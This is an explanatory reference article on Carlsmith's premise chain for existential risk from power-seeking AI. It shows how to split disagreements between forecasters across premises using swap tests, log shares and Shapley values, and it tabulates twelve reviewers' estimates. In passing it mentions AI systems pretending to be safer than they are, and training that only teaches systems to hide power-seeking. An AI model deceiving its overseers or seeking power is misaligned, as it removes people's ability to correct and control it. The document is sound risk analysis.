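# Breaking AI catastrophe into a chain of premises to find where estimates diverge

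## The six-premise argument and what counts as a crux

A premise chain is a way of estimating the probability of an event that needs several other things to happen first. The estimator lists the steps, gives each one a probability assuming the earlier steps have happened, and multiplies the probabilities. Several researchers who worry that advanced artificial intelligence could permanently end human control over the future have used such chains to estimate the probability of that outcome. The best documented chain comes from Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he split the danger into six premises and arrived at a probability of about 5% by 2070.

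The method addresses a practical problem with single estimates, which don't show why people disagree. If one person puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 1% and another at 50%, an onlooker learns only how far apart they are. The person at 1% may doubt that anyone will build sufficiently capable machines in time. She may instead expect the machines but trust engineers to make them safe, or expect accidents but trust governments to contain them. Different evidence bears on each of these opinions. This problem came up in an early exchange under Carlsmith's forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021). Rob Bensinger, a commenter, objected that 5% amounts to 95% confidence that no such disaster will come. That seemed to him like a great deal of confidence, because the world looked to him like one where the disaster happens. He granted that a full version of his objection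 would have to address the details of the argument. Until someone does that, the two sides are comparing only their overall probabilities, and it is hard to see what would change either side's mind.

### Conditional probability and the chain rule

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the supposition that another is true. Take a traveller who has to reach an airport by train on a winter morning. She puts the chance of heavy snow at 30%. If it snows, she thinks there is a 50% chance that the railway cancels her train. If it snows and the railway cancels the train, she gives herself an 80% chance of missing her flight. The chain rule of probability gives the chance of all three together as a product, 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.12, or 12%. In symbols, with a vertical bar for "given":

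P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The rule is exact even when the steps influence one another, provided that each probability is conditional on the steps before it. It is easy to use an unconditional probability by mistake. Suppose the railway also cancels 2% of trains on mornings without snow. The chance of a cancellation across all mornings is then about 16% (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.02). A traveller who multiplied 30% by 16% would get about 5% for the chance of both snow and a cancelled train, when the right answer is 15%.

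A second traveller thinks this railway copes well with snow. He agrees with the first about the weather and the flight but puts the chance of a cancellation at only 10%, so his product is 2.4%. They couldn't tell from the totals alone, 12% and 2.4%, where they disagreed. The written steps show that they disagree only about the cancellation, so they can look up the railway's record instead of the weather forecast.

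### The premises and their numbers

Carlsmith's chain of premises concerns the danger from AI systems that pursue objectives their makers did not intend and seek power over people because power helps with almost any objective, an idea usually called instrumental convergence. The premises refer to APS systems, which have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that confer real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, political or military strategy, hacking and persuasion. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. Strategic awareness means that this model is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over humans. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, plans in this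 sense but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game.

All six premises have a deadline of 2070, and each one after the first is conditional on those above it being true. The running product in the last column is this report's own calculation.

| Premise | What has to be true | Carlsmith, 2021 | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
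| 2. Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. High-impact failures | Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage, in 2021 dollars | 65% | 13.5% |
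| 5. Disempowerment | Some of this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives a short reason for each number. His 65% on timelines comes from his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on other Open Philanthropy studies, and he invites readers who forecast differently to use their own figure. His 20% doubt about incentives comes mainly from the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised systems might do the work that seems to require a planning agent. On alignment difficulty, he is unsure how hard it will be to train power-seeking out of a system and how often a dangerous system would still look worth deploying. A system might pretend to be safer than it is,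 but he regards that as a fairly specific behaviour that developers will probably be watching for.

Carlsmith's estimate goes back up to 65% for premise 4 because it is conditional on the earlier premises, and anyone who has granted premises 2 and 3 has already granted that people are probably building systems that are both dangerous and tempting to use. The remaining 35% reflects his expectation of warning shots (early, limited failures that could prompt a corrective response), possible limits on what the systems can do, and everyone's strong interest in avoiding mistakes on that scale. He puts the cost of Hurricane Katrina at about $160 billion, so the damage threshold is roughly six times that. It is also far below the $16 trillion that one estimate he cites gives for the cost of Covid-19 to the United States. Going from that much damage to the loss of all human power is an enormous step,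 so he gives premise 5 only 40%, though he adds that a world that had suffered such damage would be in dire shape. He admits he had not given the sixth premise much thought.

Carlsmith soon came to think the total was too low. In a March 2022 talk, published as *Video and transcript of presentation on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he put it above 10% and said he had raised his estimates especially for premises two through five, but had not pinned down the new figures. A May 2022 note in the report repeats the total of more than 10%. He does not seem to have published a number for each premise to go with it. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, from October 2023, still uses his 2021 estimates for the premises when it compares his views with those of a panel of forecasters.

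The missing breakdown matters because quite different changes of mind could produce the same total. By this reference's own arithmetic, the product would be 10% if he had raised each of premises 2 to 5 by a little under a fifth, to about 94%, 47%, 77% and 47%. It would also be 10% if he had raised only alignment difficulty, from 40% to 78%. His remark about premises 2 to 5 favours something like the first explanation.

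### Why give numbers, and how far to trust them

Carlsmith says he used numbers because phrases such as "significant risk" mean very different things to different people. He hoped that a probability on each premise would let readers say where they disagreed with him, and he wrote under the forum post that he wanted to give people premises they could agree or disagree with at "a somewhat fine-grained level". Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used the report this way. He assigned his own probabilities to the six premises before looking at Carlsmith's figures and got 3% overall, then raised this to about 4% because he thought his estimate for the fourth premise had been too low. In the Alignment Newsletter, he attributed the remaining difference from Carlsmith's estimate mainly to his own greater optimism about possible remedies, and called that difference tiny compared with the overall uncertainty.

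Carlsmith warns that his premises are not worded precisely enough for the kind of forecasting that prediction markets need, and that two people who disagree about a premise may be interpreting it differently. This complicates any comparison of their estimates. One person working through the chain alone can at least keep to a single interpretation. The overall question, whether humans will be permanently disempowered by 2070, seems to him less ambiguous than the individual premises, which is a difficulty for a method meant to make vague disagreements specific.

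A single person's estimates also vary. When Carlsmith tried low-end and high-end values for the premises, the product ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. A difference between two people's estimates of, say, 4% and 8% is therefore smaller than the variation in his own central estimate. He also worries about the influence of his friends and colleagues, most of whom already take the danger seriously. To address the suspicion that multiplying many steps tends to give too low a figure, he includes versions of the argument with fewer premises in an appendix.

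Finally, the product of the six probabilities is a lower bound on the risk, because humanity could lose power to AI without all six premises holding. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, with no strong incentive, or deploy one by accident even though it did not look attractive. A system that falls short of the APS definition might also seek power. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases, and in the forum discussion he doubted that they made up more than about half of the risk. He leaves out any catastrophe that does not centre on power-seeking, such as one in which AI puts the wrong humans in charge. A person's stated total, the figure she gives when asked directly, can therefore reasonably exceed the product of her six probabilities. Because the two figures measure different things, one person's stated total is not directly comparable with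 another's product.

### Cruxes, and three sources of a difference

A belief is a crux if agreeing on it would close most of the gap between two people's totals. For the two travellers, the crux is how this railway performs in snow. People can argue a lot about a premise that isn't a crux. If one person gives 95% to premise 6 and another gives 85%, they may argue at length about whether a future run by machines could be good, but full agreement would change either total by only about a tenth of its value. In his 2022 talk, Carlsmith said of this premise that "it's rarely the crux".

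The premise with the widest gap between two people's scores may often be the crux, but it isn't always. Scores can differ for more than one reason, and the difference only sometimes reflects a belief the two could argue over.

In the simplest case, two people estimate a premise differently because they hold different beliefs about the world. Carlsmith finds it plausible that training a system hard against any power-seeking its developers can observe would remove much of the tendency. Someone who expects such training only to make systems better at hiding the tendency will put premise 3 well above his 40%. This is a factual disagreement that experiments could provide evidence on, and it is their crux if it accounts for most of the gap between their overall estimates.

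People may also read the words differently. Carlsmith uses "incentives" more broadly than most readers would guess. If people will buy tables, and only flammable tables can be made, he would say there are incentives to make flammable tables, even though every buyer would prefer nonflammable ones. A reader who misses this will give premise 2 too low a probability while agreeing with him about the economics. He defines "advanced capability" even more loosely. He deliberately includes fairly weak systems, notes that some of them might not be threatening, and tells readers who want a sharper definition to use their own. Suppose one reader keeps the weak standard and gives 90% to timelines and 20% to disempowerment. Another reader takes the term to mean machines that can do nearly any job better and more cheaply than people. She gives 60% and 30%, because such machines are harder to build and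 harder to stop. If their other four answers match, their totals match as well (0.90 × 0.20 and 0.60 × 0.30 are both 0.18). Their answers on these two premises quite possibly differ only because they define "advanced capability" differently.

The remaining possibility is that a single underlying belief affects a person's answers on several premises at once. The obvious candidate is a belief about how competently institutions respond to trouble. This matters in Carlsmith's reasoning under premise 3, where regulation and liability make a doubtful system less attractive to deploy, under premise 4, in the response to warning shots, and under premise 5, in whether the world gets its act together. He said in the talk that optimism on that last point would depend on what a person made of the response to Covid-19. Someone with more faith in institutions who halved his numbers for all three premises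 would arrive at 0.6% instead of his 5%. The two would appear to disagree about three separate premises when they disagree only about institutions. Shah's explanation of his own lower figure fits this pattern, since "possible remedies" is not itself a premise and could plausibly affect several.

Views about AI itself can do the same. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes a version strong enough to support the argument from power-seeking. A reader who agrees would probably lower their estimates for premises 3, 4 and 5 together.

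Conditioning strictly on the earlier premises should reduce such effects. At premise 5, the person who trusts institutions is assuming a trillion dollars of damage that competent institutions should have prevented, so she should now trust them less. The scores alone don't show whether people actually revise their opinions this way. If one person gives 20% on alignment difficulty and another gives 60%, they may disagree about training, have different machines in mind, or trust governments to different degrees. Telling these explanations apart requires the reasons people wrote next to their numbers, or a check on whether the same people give high estimates on premise after premise.

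## How a gap between two estimates is divided among premises

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, gave his own probabilities for the six premises. They multiply to 30%, about 25 percentage points above Carlsmith's 5.1%. The two gave the same probabilities for timelines and for whether permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe, and Lifland's are higher for the other four premises. Lifland also put the chance of any AI-mediated existential catastrophe at 35–40%, but that figure includes routes outside the chain, so it isn't comparable to Carlsmith's 5.1%. There are several ways to divide the 25-point gap among the premises, and they don't all give the same answer.

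### Swapping one answer at a time

The simplest method, a swap test, is to replace one answer in one person's chain with the other person's, multiply again and see how far the total moves. Carlsmith gives disempowerment 40% and Lifland gives it 80%. Using Lifland's 80% in Carlsmith's chain doubles the product from 5.1% to 10.3%, a rise of 5 points. Using Carlsmith's 40% in Lifland's chain halves the product from 30% to 15%, a fall of 15 points. The same disagreement moves the total by three times as many points when the test starts from Lifland's chain, because halving 30% subtracts more than doubling 5.1% adds.

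The table gives the swaps for each premise in percentage points. The last column uses a different method, log shares, which the next part explains. All the calculations are original to this reference.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Lifland | Lifland's answer in Carlsmith's chain | Carlsmith's answer in Lifland's chain | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 65% | 65% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | +0.6 | −3.3 | 7% |
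| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 75% | +4.5 | −14.0 | 36% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 90% | +2.0 | −8.3 | 18% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 80% | +5.1 | −15.0 | 39% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Product, or sum of the column | 5.1% | 30.0% | +12 | −41 | 100% |

The effects of the four swaps don't add up to the 25-point gap in either column. Starting from Carlsmith's answers, they total only about half the gap, and starting from Lifland's, they total more than one and a half times the gap. This is because each higher answer has a larger effect when the others are also high, and changing one answer at a time can't divide that joint effect among the premises.

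One way to make the parts add up to the full gap is to replace Carlsmith's estimates with Lifland's one premise at a time, leaving each replacement in place. Doing this in the order of the premises adds 0.6 points for incentives, 5.1 for alignment difficulty, 4.2 for high-impact failures and 15.0 for disempowerment. Working backwards instead adds 5.1 points for disempowerment, 4.0 for high-impact failures, 12.4 for alignment difficulty and 3.3 for incentives. Reversing the order therefore reduces disempowerment's share of the gap from 60% to 21%.

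Banks have the same problem when they forecast losses on loans. A bank may multiply the probability of default, the amount a borrower will owe at default and the fraction of that debt it will lose, and when the forecast misses, it wants to know which component was wrong. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites*, give the example of a shop that expects to sell 16 items at $2 each but sells 10 at $1, so sales come to $10 instead of $32. Correcting the price first attributes $16 of the $22 gap to price and $6 to volume. Correcting the volume first attributes $12 to volume and $10 to price. The two results differ by $6, which is the product of the two errors ($1 times 6 items) and is due to both jointly. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) points out that when such a joint effect is large, assigning it to one factor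 or the other can give quite different results.

The choice of starting point can change the result more in statistics than it does here. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) examines a standard method for explaining why an average outcome differs between two groups. In one set of intensive-care patients, the death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. Differences in the patients' condition on admission explained 2.1 points of that gap when women were the reference group, but −0.7 points when men were. The negative figure would mean that the differences slightly favoured the men, though it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The paper recommends always reporting the results for both reference groups.

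In a premise chain, the effect of a swap can't change sign in this way. If Lifland's answer on a premise is higher, putting it into Carlsmith's chain always raises the product, and the reverse swap always lowers Lifland's. For these two, the premises also rank in the same order of effect in both chains. The order can differ when two people disagree in opposite directions on different premises. Suppose one person gives 40% and 80% to a chain of two premises, and another gives 80% and 32%. Their products are 32% and 26%, so someone who saw only the totals might think they nearly agreed. In the first person's chain, swapping the first premise moves the total by 32 points and swapping the second moves it by 19. In the other person's chain, the same swaps move it by 13 and 38 points. The first person would therefore name the first premise as the important one, and the other person would name the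 second.

### Log shares

Mei and Lin recommend averaging the results over every possible order of replacement. This average is the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, and *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023) describes it as a popular way to keep the result from depending on how the factors are numbered. Four premises have 24 possible orders. For Carlsmith and Lifland, averaging over all 24 assigns 9.6 points of the gap to disempowerment, 8.8 to alignment difficulty, 4.7 to high-impact failures and 1.8 to incentives.

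A shorter calculation gives nearly the same division. Lifland's product is 5.84 times Carlsmith's. His answers are 1.125 times as high on incentives, 1.875 times on alignment difficulty, 1.385 times on high-impact failures and 2 times on disempowerment, and those four ratios multiply to 5.84. They stay the same whichever chain one starts from and whichever answer one replaces first. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so each premise can have a share of the whole:

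log share of a premise = ln(second person's answer ÷ first person's answer) ÷ ln(second person's product ÷ first person's product)

Disempowerment's share of the gap is ln 2 ÷ ln 5.84, or 0.693 ÷ 1.765, which is 39%. Alignment difficulty gets 36%, high-impact failures 18% and incentives 7%, while the two premises on which the men agree get 0%. Averaging over all 24 orders gives nearly the same shares, at 39%, 35%, 19% and 7%. Mei and Lin explain that taking logarithms amounts to averaging over all orders with the logarithm of the total as the target, and that the parts can then be rescaled to add up to the original gap. After rescaling, disempowerment accounts for 9.8 of the 25 points.

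We can also use a log share to work out how the ratio between two people's estimates would change if a premise came true. If the first four premises had all come true, AI systems seeking power would already have done a trillion dollars of damage. Each person's estimate would then be the product of their last two answers, which is 38% for Carlsmith and 76% for Lifland. The ratio between their estimates would have fallen from nearly 6 to 2, but the gap would have grown from 25 to 38 percentage points.

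That difference between ratios and points makes it harder to say whether disempowerment is the crux for this pair. If Lifland and Carlsmith agreed on the premise, at any figure, Lifland's total would be 2.9 times Carlsmith's instead of 5.8 times. By the log share, that would close only 39% of the gap, too little to make the premise a crux. Measured in points, the result depends on the figure they agree on. Agreement at Carlsmith's 40% would leave their totals 10 points apart, close enough for the premise to be a crux, but agreement at Lifland's 80% would leave them 20 points apart, which is too far.

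Logarithms are also very sensitive to small probabilities. A difference between 0.1% and 1% on a premise counts as much as one between 10% and 100%, although few people can tell a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-a-hundred chance when judging the distant future. This matters for the full panel of reviewers, where one person answered 0.1% on alignment difficulty. Zero has no logarithm, so Mei and Lin, who meet zeros whenever a borrower doesn't default, replace them with a tiny positive number and suggest trying several to see whether the result changes. The shares also become hard to read when two people differ in opposite directions. For the pair with products of 32% and 26%, the shares are −311% and 411%. These add up to 100%, but it is more informative to give the ratios, which show that one answer doubles from the first person to the second and the other falls by 60%.

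### One belief behind three answers

All of these methods assume that a person could change one answer and leave the rest alone. That is a poor assumption when a common factor influences several answers, and the shares assigned to the premises can then be misleading, as a small invented example shows.

Suppose an optimist and a pessimist are estimating the probability of an outcome that requires three events. They agree that the world is either bad, in which case each event has a probability of 0.9, or good, in which case each has a probability of 0.2. The bad world might be one where institutions respond poorly to trouble. They also agree that the events are independent within either world, so one happening doesn't change the probability of the others. They disagree only about the probability that the world is bad, which the optimist puts at 0.2 and the pessimist at 0.6.

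The optimist's probability for the first premise is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34. To estimate the second, she has to suppose that the first is true, which is evidence about which world she lives in. The bad world contributes 0.18 of her 0.34, so her probability for the bad world rises from 20% to 0.18 ÷ 0.34, or 53%. Her probability for the second premise is then 0.53 × 0.9 + 0.47 × 0.2, or about 0.57. When she supposes that the second premise is also true, her probability for the bad world rises to 84%, and her probability for the third premise is 0.78. The pessimist reasons the same way, but his probability for the bad world starts at 60% and rises to 87% and then 97%.

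| Premise | Optimist | Pessimist | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.34 | 0.62 | 57% |
| Second, given the first | 0.57 | 0.81 | 33% |
| Third, given the first two | 0.78 | 0.88 | 11% |
| Product | 0.15 | 0.44 | |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) Both chains are correct. The two people have only one disagreement, and it isn't about any of the premises, although the shares make it look as if they disagree mainly about the first, somewhat about the second and hardly at all about the third. The three premises are interchangeable, so whichever one the questioner asked about first would have had the 57%. Log shares remove the effect of the order in which one swaps the answers, but not the effect of the order in which people answer the questions. The early premises get the largest shares because each premise the optimist grants is evidence for the bad world, which brings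 her closer to the pessimist before she reaches the next question.

The swap test does no better. If the optimist adopts the pessimist's 0.62 on the first premise and keeps her other two answers, her total rises from 15% to 28%. But she couldn't consistently hold those three answers. Given what she believes about good and bad worlds, she would answer 0.62 only if she thought there was a 60% chance that the world is bad. Her other two answers would then have to rise as well, and her total would reach 44%. The swap test therefore assigns 13 points to the first premise, although the change of mind behind the new answer would raise her total by 29.

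Lifland is higher than Carlsmith on all four premises where they differ, as one would expect if a single belief lay behind the difference, but four separate disagreements could produce the same scores. A single belief could again be about how well institutions respond. It could also be about the number of developers who would all have to avoid deploying a dangerous system, which Lifland thinks the framing of the argument leads readers to underrate. Their log shares don't get smaller along the chain as they do in the example, but that is only weak evidence against a common factor. A belief about institutions probably has little to do with whether people want to build planning agents and a great deal to do with whether people can stop them, so it could easily affect premise 5 more than premise 2.

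### When people forget to condition

Carlsmith warns that people may struggle to imagine properly updating on the earlier premises, and so may treat the premises as less correlated than they are. In the extreme case, someone answers each question as though it were the first. The optimist would then give 0.34 three times and arrive at 3.9% instead of 15%. The pessimist would give 0.62 three times and arrive at 24% instead of 44%.

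Both totals are too low, but the mistake lowers the optimist's proportionally more. Her total falls to about a quarter of its correct value, while his falls to a little over half. She starts out thinking the bad world unlikely, so supposing that an earlier premise came true should raise her later estimates more, and ignoring it lowers her total more. The ratio between the two totals therefore grows from about 3 to about 6, but the gap in points shrinks from 29 to 20, so whether the mistake makes people look further apart depends on the measure. The log shares become a third each, which makes a single disagreement look like three equal ones.

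The two people may not make the same mistake. If only the pessimist forgets to condition, the optimist's total is 15% and the pessimist's is 24%, or 1.6 times as high. If only the optimist forgets, the totals are 3.9% and 44%, and the pessimist's is 11 times as high. Their disagreement about the world is the same in every case. Much of an apparent gap between two real people could therefore come from how carefully each of them read the words "given that the earlier premises are true". The discussion of whether long chains push estimates down covers experiments on how badly people condition.

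Correlation also affects how uncertain a single person should be. Carlsmith drew probabilities at random from a range for each premise. This gave a narrower spread of totals than combining all his low answers or all his high ones, but he noted that the method missed some kinds of correlation. Separate random draws are seldom high on every premise at once. If one belief about institutions affects several answers, a person who is unsure of that belief should give more weight than the draws suggest to the possibility that those answers are all too low or all too high.

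### Questions that would expose a common factor

A chain uses only one probability per premise, but a few more questions would show how closely related a person thinks the premises are. The easiest approach is to ask for the probability of a later premise both on its own and given the earlier ones. The optimist would say 34% for the second premise on its own and 57% given the first, whereas someone who thought the premises were unrelated would give the same figure twice. One can also ask about the second premise given that the first is false. The optimist would say 22%, and the difference between 22% and 57% measures how strongly she links the two.

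Some of these questions would be pointless in Carlsmith's chain, such as how much damage deployed APS systems will do if nobody can build them. Others make sense, and Carlsmith has answered one. In a shorter version of the argument that leaves out the premise about incentives, he gives alignment difficulty 35% instead of 40%, because without strong incentives fewer dangerous systems would look attractive enough to deploy. He puts the chance of strong incentives at 80%. Taken literally, these round numbers imply that he would give alignment difficulty only about 15% if incentives were weak (0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.35). His estimate of alignment difficulty therefore depends more on incentives than the difference between 40% and 35% suggests.

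Answers like these show that one person links the premises, but not that the link explains why two people differ. To find that out, someone has to guess the common factor, state it, and ask both people how likely it is and what their totals would be with and without it. The optimist and the pessimist would both give a total of 73% in the bad world and 0.8% in the good one. They would disagree only about the chance of the bad world, which the optimist puts at 20% and the pessimist at 60%, so that is where further argument or evidence would help. If their totals still differed within each world, they would also disagree about something else.

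One could, for instance, ask Carlsmith and Lifland for their totals assuming that governments respond to the first serious AI accidents by quickly restricting the systems responsible, and again assuming that they don't. If their totals nearly matched under both assumptions, their crux would be how governments respond, even though no premise in the chain is about that. The assumption has to be worded precisely enough that both have the same thing in mind, without assuming the outcome. Supposing that governments always succeed in containing AI, for example, would close any gap but reveal little about why they disagree.

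The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, used questions of this form in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people selected for their unusually accurate records on short-range questions. The interviewers asked which events would substantially change each person's probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and turned the replies into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and what their probability of extinction would be if it did or didn't happen. Among the questions compared with popular ones from forecasting websites, the most informative on average was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffectual. This fits the idea that beliefs about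 institutions affect people's overall estimates, but the question combines the harm with the response, so the result doesn't show which of the two would change the forecasters' minds.

Those scores measure how much an answer would move one person. For two people who disagree, the institute uses the value of discrimination, which is how much learning the answer to a question should be expected to change the gap between them. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues found in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the answer to one of their best questions resolving by 2030 would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

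## The twelve reviewers' probabilities, premise by premise

Carlsmith made public twelve reviews of his draft report, including Lifland's. His employer, Open Philanthropy, began collecting the reviews in 2021 and asked each reviewer to comment on every stage of the argument and give a probability for each premise. Carlsmith wrote replies into many of the reviews. An economist who works on AI also sent a review but declined to make it public.

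Open Philanthropy approached a few reviewers because it expected them to disagree with Carlsmith, in either direction, and wanted their best objections. It approached others to learn how thoughtful people from different backgrounds would react, and found some through a note to the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre for philosophy and economics. Four of the twelve are academic philosophers: Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace. Ben Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo, Neel Nanda and Nate Soares worked on AI risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had studied economics, described himself as less steeped in the AI debate. Two reviewers stayed anonymous, a software engineer on an AI research team (Anonymous 1) and an academic computer scientist (Anonymous 2). When a forum reader remarked on the lack of mainstream machine-learning researchers, Carlsmith replied that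 he would like more reviews from them, but that learning their reaction hadn't been the priority.

The panel can't show how common any view is among experts because of how Open Philanthropy put it together. The median stated total lies between 2% and 3.5%, and inviting two more pessimists would have moved it to about 6%. The panel is more useful for the reasons its members gave for their numbers after reading the same argument closely. The reviewers also answered at different times. Carlsmith added Lifland's review in October 2022 and Levinstein's in July 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those dates, so Levinstein's 75% for timelines may reflect news that the earlier reviewers didn't have.

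Open Philanthropy told reviewers on its form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, that it wanted only rough probabilities for imprecise claims. The reviewers had read Carlsmith's numbers in the report before answering, and the form listed all six again before the question about the overall probability. Aschenbrenner (2021) wrote that Carlsmith's 80% for incentives seemed right to him, and he also accepted Carlsmith's figures for alignment difficulty and high-impact failures. Four of the twelve reviewers gave exactly 80% for incentives. They may simply have agreed with Carlsmith, but if his numbers influenced theirs, the reviewers' real disagreements are probably larger than their answers suggest. Shah's blind scores in the Alignment Newsletter were still close to Carlsmith's.

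### The answers

The table gives the answers in percent, ordered from the highest stated total to the lowest. A dash marks a blank. The products are this reference's own calculation, with Wallace's blank counted as 100%.

| Reviewer | 1. Timelines | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment difficulty | 4. High-impact failures | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
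| Soares (quick answers) | 85 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 | 69 | over 77 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 44 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 11 | 12 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 | 9 |
| *Carlsmith* | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5.1 | 5 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 1.7 | 2 |
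| Anonymous 1 | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2.3 | 2 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99 | 50 | – | over 80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | – | below 0.001 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |

The highest total is more than three million times the lowest. For nine of the twelve reviewers, the stated total is within a percentage point of the product of their six premise probabilities, so it provides little independent check on them. This match is expected, because reviewers were asked for the probability of catastrophe from scenarios in which all six premises hold, which equals that product by the chain rule.

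Garfinkel's case suggests that some reviewers would have given a different figure if they hadn't multiplied their probabilities for the premises. He said afterwards that his 0.4% was only what his answers implied, and that he was a little surprised by how small it was. At the time, he would have predicted a total closer to a couple of percent. He thought the number of steps might have pushed the figure down, even if the argument really does need all of them. His predicted total would have put him level with Wallace and Anonymous 1 in the last column.

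Kokotajlo is the only reviewer whose two figures differ greatly. His answers multiply to 44%, but he put his total at 65%. In the discussion of the reviews, he attributed the gap to the multiple-stage objection, the claim that multiplying many steps tends to give too low a number. He also thought that people should give some weight to the views of the most pessimistic researchers. If he kept his 77% for timelines, his other five answers would have to multiply to 84% instead of 57% to give a total of 65%, so they would need to average about 97% instead of 89%. His answers therefore understate how worried he is, but the two totals don't show which premises he would raise.

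### Why the pessimists' numbers are high

Soares, who was then running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group long pessimistic about AI, is the hardest reviewer to fit into the table. *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Soares 2021) uses a shorter version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix, with three premises: APS systems become feasible, alignment is difficult in Carlsmith's sense, and deployed systems then disempower humanity to the point of existential catastrophe. Soares gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, for a product of 77%, and thought even that was too low. Later in the comments, he estimated all six premises off the cuff, rounding to the nearest 5%, and got 69%. He had guessed that the longer chain would give him a lower figure, and he offered the result as an example of the multiple-stage objection affecting his own estimates.

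He was confident about timelines partly because sceptics had trouble naming new hurdles as significant as those AI had already overcome. Fifteen years earlier, people could point to tasks that AI couldn't do, such as recognising images or playing Go well, and say that real intelligence must be far off. Machines had since done nearly all of them. Carlsmith wasn't convinced, pointing out that after more than fifty years of good neuroscience, researchers may still be less than halfway to emulating a human brain, and that AI progress could be similarly slow.

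Soares said that a probability of 90% or 95% on alignment difficulty didn't require him to think the engineering problem was extraordinarily hard. He expected it to be hard enough that nobody would solve it between the first sufficiently capable system being built and someone deploying one. He also expected developers to deploy systems with visible flaws, because a rival was about to do worse or because people had talked themselves into it. Carlsmith's premise covers both how hard it is to build a safe system and how attractive it is to deploy a dangerous one, and much of Soares's high probability comes from the second part. The gap between Carlsmith's 40% and Soares's 90% is therefore partly a disagreement about how developers will behave, though a reader who saw only the scores would probably think it was about machine learning.

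Two further beliefs support his 95% for disempowerment. He thought few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so a system that did the damage described in premise 4 would probably not stop there. He also expected governments to waste any warning they got. His example was Covid-19, which he called a ten-trillion-dollar warning shot about pandemics that hadn't led to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling but thought the reactions to the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island were also instructive. He said that if a rogue AI crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people, he could imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb one another's computing centres. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough but didn't expect one, because so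 few systems would be capable of that much damage and no more.

That exchange helped explain their disagreement in a way the scores couldn't. The two came closer on how the world would respond to an enormous AI disaster but still disagreed about whether a disaster of that size would come first. Carlsmith also said he had been thinking of revising premise 5 to reflect a stronger link between trillion-dollar damage and full disempowerment.

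On a log scale, disempowerment accounts for 33% of the gap between Carlsmith's product and Soares's 69%, and alignment difficulty for 31%. Soares's pessimism about institutions affects his answers to both, so it looks like a common factor. Carlsmith agreed that he was less pessimistic about the world's competence, but he didn't think this fully explained the difference. He thought he also gave more weight to fairly hopeful possibilities on many separate questions, including how easy alignment is, how suddenly capabilities arrive and whether planning agents become the main kind of AI. He could therefore doubt several premises that Soares put above 90%, and together these doubts lowered his product.

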